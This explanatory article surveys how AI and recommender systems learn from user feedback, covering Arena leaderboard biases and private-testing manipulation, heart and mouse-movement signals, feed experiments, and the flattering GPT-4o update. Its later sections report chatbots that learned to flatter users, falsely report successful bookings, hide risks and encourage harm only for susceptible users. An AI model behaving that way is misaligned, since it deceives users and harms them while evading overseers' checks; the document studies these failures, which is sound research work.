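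The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that were common in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most people voted. Voters still preferred the same answers but were less willing to accept either one.

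The rise remained when the researchers controlled for the kinds of prompts people wrote. Individual voters also became harsher over time, so the rise wasn't only due to stricter new voters. However, Arena identifies voters by their network address, so some apparent individuals may be several people. The most likely cause is that better models raised people's expectations.

A company that relies on thumbs-down rates could therefore conclude that an unchanged model was getting worse. It also isn't safe to combine ratings from different years in a training set as if they meant the same thing. Chen and his co-authors suggest keeping some unchanged models as a reference. When they adjusted for how much harsher people had become each month, which they estimated from votes on other models, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

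### Private testing and manipulation

A developer can test several private versions of a model on Arena and release only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Every score contains some chance error, so the highest of several scores is usually too high. With a standard error of 10 points, the highest score among 27 identical entries would be about 20 points too high on average.

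Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, entered one of its models in Arena twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the scores give no evidence of a real difference. That is true, but a developer who can pick the higher score still benefits from this kind of chance variation.

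The size of the benefit is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points for 10 versions and about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive.

New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the advantage of choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters, whose preferences may differ from those of other users. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. The blogger Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer.

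Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which they could use for training. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts judged by a language model, so the result may not apply to live votes.

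Hiding the models' names doesn't fully protect the votes from manipulation. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that simple software could recognise a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy. Someone could use such software to vote consistently for or against that model. In simulations, roughly a thousand such votes were enough to change the ranking near the top. Arena worked with the researchers on defences and said it knew of no actual attempts.

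A few honest votes can decide first place. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. The two models were both versions of GPT-4 and practically tied, so the result shows that first place can mean little, not that the voting was faulty.

Arena has since added safeguards. It limits how often the same prompt counts, discards votes from people who tried to make a model reveal its name, and filters out users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Some voters may not read the answers. On *RSI Arena* (2026), a small site that ran for four days, 1,291 of 1,685 votes passed checks that included whether the voter had time to read both answers.

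As of October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* policy still lets developers test several private versions of a model and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score, but Arena instead marks a newly released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. According to the policy, Arena releases "a fraction of the data". In May 2025, when it was called LMArena, it had promised to share all the votes behind the leaderboard.

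### Training on hearts

Most people who use chatbots never vote on Arena, and few give feedback in the products they do use. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users press buttons such as thumbs up or thumbs down. Like people who upvote, these users may not be typical, and they may react only to certain kinds of conversation.

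In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot using the heart reactions that users could add by holding a finger on an answer. Users added hearts to about 0.1% of answers. The researchers collected a million answers, chosen so that 10% had hearts, and trained a classifier to predict which ones did.

Across ten versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. This doesn't show that better answers brought them back, since people who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and keep using the chatbot.

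Han and colleagues then used the classifier to train the chatbot, along with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They gave hearts a small or a large weight and compared the results with a version trained without hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No hearts | Small weight | Large weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
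| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts is well beyond chance, but it amounts to only about 280 more per million answers. The 9.7% increase is much less certain, with a 95% range from about 1% to 19%. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, while its answers stayed about the same length.

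Predicted hearts can be a poor training goal, as the extra goodbyes show. Users often added a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The chatbot trained with the large weight on hearts began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving, sometimes in every reply. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

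More hearts would not necessarily fix the classifier's other weaknesses. It gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing, and it was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Thumbs-up data raise similar concerns and contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update described in the next section.

### Mouse movements and gaze

People leave traces of how they read an answer, even if they never press a button. Chang and colleagues tested whether these traces reveal preferences. They used 1,336 multi-turn question-and-answer tasks from 59 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

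Each worker chose a topic, asked at least three questions about it and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. In about half of the tasks they saw one answer at a time, and in the other 695 they saw answers from two models side by side. The website recorded the mouse's position every tenth of a second and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. After each question, the worker rated the answers and said which they preferred.

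Predicting these preferences from the text alone was hard because the language models were all fairly good and the workers didn't know the topics well. Reward models trained on the text were right about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. A simpler model that used the answers' lengths and the workers' behaviour, but not the wording, reached 64%. People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read more of it.

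The useful signal depended on the length of the answer. People could read a short answer without touching the mouse, so the model relied more on gaze. For a long answer, they had to move the mouse to the text and scroll, so the mouse's position closely followed their eyes. This is convenient for developers because websites can record mouse movements without a webcam.

Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a version of DPO. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers out of 10 before and after training.

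| Information used to predict preferences | Correct predictions | Gain in score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 55% | 0.12 |
| Lengths and gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
| Lengths and mouse | 63% | 0.35 |
| Lengths, mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |

The most accurate predictions didn't produce the best language models. Adding gaze data raised prediction accuracy by about one point but cut the language model's improvement almost in half, perhaps because webcam estimates of gaze are noisy. Answers became about 11% shorter with mouse data, so longer answers don't explain the improvement from that data.

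Training directly on the workers' stated preferences raised the score by only 0.11. This doesn't show that mouse movements are better evidence than people's own choices, because only the predictions came with a level of confidence, which let the training give more weight to the clearest cases.

The 64% is probably too high as well, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the choices they later tested the model on. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%. Each figure also has a margin of error of almost four percentage points, and 27 people completed 80% of the tasks. Paid workers who know they must choose between two answers may read more carefully than users who see a single answer and have no reason to rate it.

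An ordinary reward model can score an answer as soon as the language model writes it, but this one needs somebody to read the answer first. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent.

### What users do next

Copying an answer, asking again and continuing a conversation are easier to record than gaze. Chang and colleagues cite 2026 work by Wang and colleagues that used clicks and copying to improve language models. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) trained models to predict many such signals for a live chatbot, including emoji reactions and requests for a new answer, but selected training data using only whether the user continued the conversation and whether they gave a thumbs-up, because these signals were the most reliable. Continuing is still ambiguous, since a user may write again because the answer was interesting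 or because it was wrong.

A user's next message can help show whether a response worked, much as a rephrased query can show that a search failed. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and ignoring unclear reactions instead of guessing what they mean. "That works, thanks" is stronger evidence from someone who has just run the code than from someone who has read a plausible answer about tax law. The paper's method for interpreting these messages has not yet been tested on real users' reactions.

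Language models that carry out whole tasks, such as writing software, give users more to react to. In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of these agents based partly on whether users download the files, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. Each reaction is to a single agent, but if the site assigns agents at random, as in an A/B test, the rates of these reactions can show which agent users react to more favourably.

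The rates still depend on what the site counts. Arena's measure of how well an agent follows directions originally counted only whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Making more mistakes therefore gave an agent more chances to score, and an agent that got everything right earned nothing. Since 30 September 2026, the measure has covered every reply that Arena can judge, so getting something right the first time counts too.

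## When people choose what they do not value

Most of the errors so far came from misreading a choice, such as thinking a user rejected a page they never saw, or mistaking trust in the ranking for approval of the page. But a system can read a choice correctly and still serve the person badly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host thinks the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

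The guest saw every chip and chose to eat it, so there is no display bias to correct. Moving the bowl at random, as FairPairs does with search results, would only confirm that the guest reaches for chips wherever they are. To learn that the guest would rather stop, the host needs other evidence, such as the guest's stated preference.

### An impulsive and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model someone scrolling through a feed as two selves that share control. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, which happens with probability $p$, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. It also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the whole session likely to follow.

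The reflective self gets an average value of $\bar{v}$ from each item while it is interested, and after each item its interest continues with probability $q$. Every item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, each with a net benefit of $\bar{v}-W$. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, which cost $W$ each and bring nothing. Adding the two parts gives

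$$E[\text{items}] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[\text{benefit}] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} .$$

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

In the simplest case, the platform changes only $p$, by choosing content that is harder to stop consuming. Let $W = 1$, $\bar{v} = 2$ and $q = 0.8$, so the user wants five items on average.

| Chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self | Average items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
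|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

An operator who tracks only session length sees steady improvement until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only $p$ varies, the content that maximizes session length always leaves the user with no net benefit. This is true even though the platform in their model aims only to make its users happy.

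Longer sessions can also mean that the user gains more. If $p$ is 0 and $q$ rises to 0.9, the user wants ten items, views ten and gains 10. The average session is as long as in the fifth row of the table, where the user gains nothing. More detailed records of session length don't help much, because swapping the values of $p$ and $q$ leaves the whole distribution of lengths unchanged.

Content that appeals to the impulsive self is often more enjoyable for the reflective self too. Suppose $\bar{v}$ is $2+p$ instead of 2. The user then benefits most when $p$ is about 0.55, with sessions of about six items. Sessions are longest, at about 14 or 15 items, when $p$ is about 0.9, but the benefit there is back to zero. The best feed for this user has some pull, but much less than the feed that keeps them longest.

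### What data could tell the cases apart

A platform can survey people after sessions of different lengths. In the model, satisfaction eventually rises with session length if $q$ is larger than $p$, and eventually falls if $p$ is larger. The platform can also ask people how long they meant to stay. In the fifth row of the table, the user wanted five items and viewed ten.

The number of users is also evidence. If a change makes some people stay longer while others stop coming, it has probably made the content harder to stop using rather than better. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest learning from how people respond to design changes. A suggested break gives the reflective self a chance to leave, so it should have little effect on people who are still enjoying themselves and a large effect on those who aren't. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science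 videos, gossip probably appeals more to the impulsive self.

These inferences depend on assumptions about how breaks and autoplay affect people. The model also assumes that users can predict how much they will benefit from a visit, but someone with a bad habit may not be able to.

### The Twitter feed experiment

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's feed gives users what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. At the same time, they used Twitter's API, its interface for outside software, to get the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement,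 such as replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes.

Participants then saw both sets of tweets in random order. They rated each tweet's tone and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones.

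| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents in the tweet | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

All six differences are statistically significant. People said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, but its political tweets less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so for politics, what people used conflicted with what they said they wanted.

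Each person rated both sets of tweets, so the differences come from how the algorithm selects tweets rather than from who uses it. The experiment didn't record whether participants engaged with the tweets they rated, so it can't show that people engage on impulse with tweets they don't want. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's selection, and they made readers happier. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed based on what people say they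 want could therefore show them less disagreement without reducing the hostility they see from their own side.

This drawback may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The small pool of tweets also limits the test, because the algorithm had picked about half of them and there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to choose from.

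### Experiments that complicate the picture

Results from other experiments on the same platform, now called X, reflect less badly on the algorithm. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), 243 users spent one week with only the algorithmic feed and another with only the chronological one, in random order. The algorithmic feed contained less news, but the news was of higher quality, and engagement was higher.

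In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It had no significant effect on wellbeing, although questions about life satisfaction may not be sensitive enough to detect a feed's effect.

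Part of the gap between engagement and values may come from misreading people's choices. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm amplified were negatively correlated with users' stated values (−0.15).

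People's likes and reposts agreed with their stated values, but their replies agreed much less, and Democrats' replies slightly contradicted their values. People often reply to argue, and X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If the algorithm treats an angry reply as a sign that the person wants more posts like that one, engineers could reduce the problem by changing the weights. This explanation is tentative, because the study recorded only 961 reactions, about 65 of them replies, from 149 people and didn't test the mechanism directly.

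The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a larger test of alternatives. Researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five new rankings, which altered their feeds on three platforms for six months during the 2024 US presidential election. The new rankings reduced polarization without reducing engagement. This shows that a platform can improve on one social measure without losing its audience, though lower polarization isn't the same as greater value to each user.

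### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Companies that train chatbots on users' reactions face a similar problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, OpenAI thinks the new reward probably made the problem worse. Someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may well like it, so the rating can accurately reflect their reaction and still be a poor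 guide to what helps them.

The checks before release had mostly looked good. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the tests had the same weakness as the training. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update because of users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

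The thumbs reward probably contributed to the flattery, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's account does not compare versions trained with and without the reward.

### Learning to manipulate susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effect of such rewards in four settings with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly retrained it on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

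| Situation | What led to good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user feels tempted by drugs, violence or theft | Support for the temptation | Encourage it |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | Report a successful booking, or discourage the trip |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | The user tries it and has a good experience | Leave out the risks |
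| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The first two settings involve different failures. The user with the failed booking gives a good rating because they falsely believe they have a ticket, and would change the rating if they learned the truth. The user who wants encouragement to take drugs knows exactly what the chatbot said and likes it.

In a variation on the first setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify them from hints in their background and encouraged only them, giving everyone else appropriate advice. A company that looked at average behaviour could easily miss this. Public tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change, even in models trained entirely on users who rewarded harm.

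The attempted fixes worked only partly. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training, the booking chatbot stopped reporting false successes but more often steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

Training on the feedback clearly caused these changes, since the researchers could compare each model before and after. They found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models. But they had designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, and they admit that the third setting is unrealistic. The experiments show what a chatbot can learn if some people react this way, but not how many real people do.

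### Surveys, delayed judgments and controls

The most direct remedy is to ask people. *Bonsai* (2025) gives the example of a platform that asks whether a post was worth the user's time. Nobody would answer that question for every post, so platforms train a model to predict the answers. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven major platforms agreed that using such predictions in ranking can improve user retention. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so most rankings still rely mainly on engagement.

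A platform can also wait before judging whether a choice was good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of the Twitter study, describe a recommender system that uses return visits as evidence of lasting value. This makes sense in the model of two selves, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app, but people may also return out of habit.

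Another method in the preprint counts passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what people say they want. This keeps the large supply of behavioural data and uses the scarcer survey answers to interpret it.

User controls let people correct a feed, but only if they remember to use them. *Compass* (2026) put prompts for reflection inside the feed. Its users rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent than a comparison group did, but neither difference was statistically significant. One person in the comparison group, which had controls outside the feed, forgot they existed. Bonsai instead builds a feed from the user's description of what they want.

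Companies may have little incentive to adopt some of these remedies, because a business that sells advertising loses money when people spend less time on its platform, even if they are happier. When Meta tested nearly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to *Bonsai*.

### Whether to trust what people say

Stated preferences have biases of their own. People may say they want serious news because saying so makes them look good, and their answers may not predict what they do. For this reason, economists have traditionally trusted choices more than stated preferences. The wording of a survey may also help create the preference it is supposed to measure.

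Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce the pressure to look good by asking 20 young adults to design a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants chose more reliable sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed to maximize engagement. But people who choose for someone else may pick what they think others ought to read. The researchers also interviewed only people who had already shown a gap between their stated preferences and their behaviour, so the interviews can't show how common the gap is.

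Ranking by stated preferences also risks paternalism, because the company takes sides in a conflict within the person. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. Someone who relaxes with gossip videos after work, and is slightly embarrassed about it, may be better off with the videos than with the documentaries they claim to want. The case for intervening is stronger when people ask for help, for example by turning on reminders to take a break, because the company is then limiting one of their choices at their own request.

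### When the feed changes the preference

Surveys and clicks are harder to interpret if the system has already influenced what people want. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 11.7% of the people who switched to X's algorithm followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their views on policy and current events also became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, although their party loyalties didn't change significantly.

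Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that they kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. A chronological feed therefore doesn't show what someone would have wanted without recommendations, because earlier recommendations influenced which accounts appear in it. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that this affects the baseline in their own study.

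A recommender system can look more accurate than it is if its recommendations change what users like. If a platform recommends an account and the user later follows it, the platform may have predicted an existing taste or created a new one. Researchers can measure this influence by randomly assigning people to different feeds, but that doesn't settle which of the resulting preferences the platform ought to satisfy.
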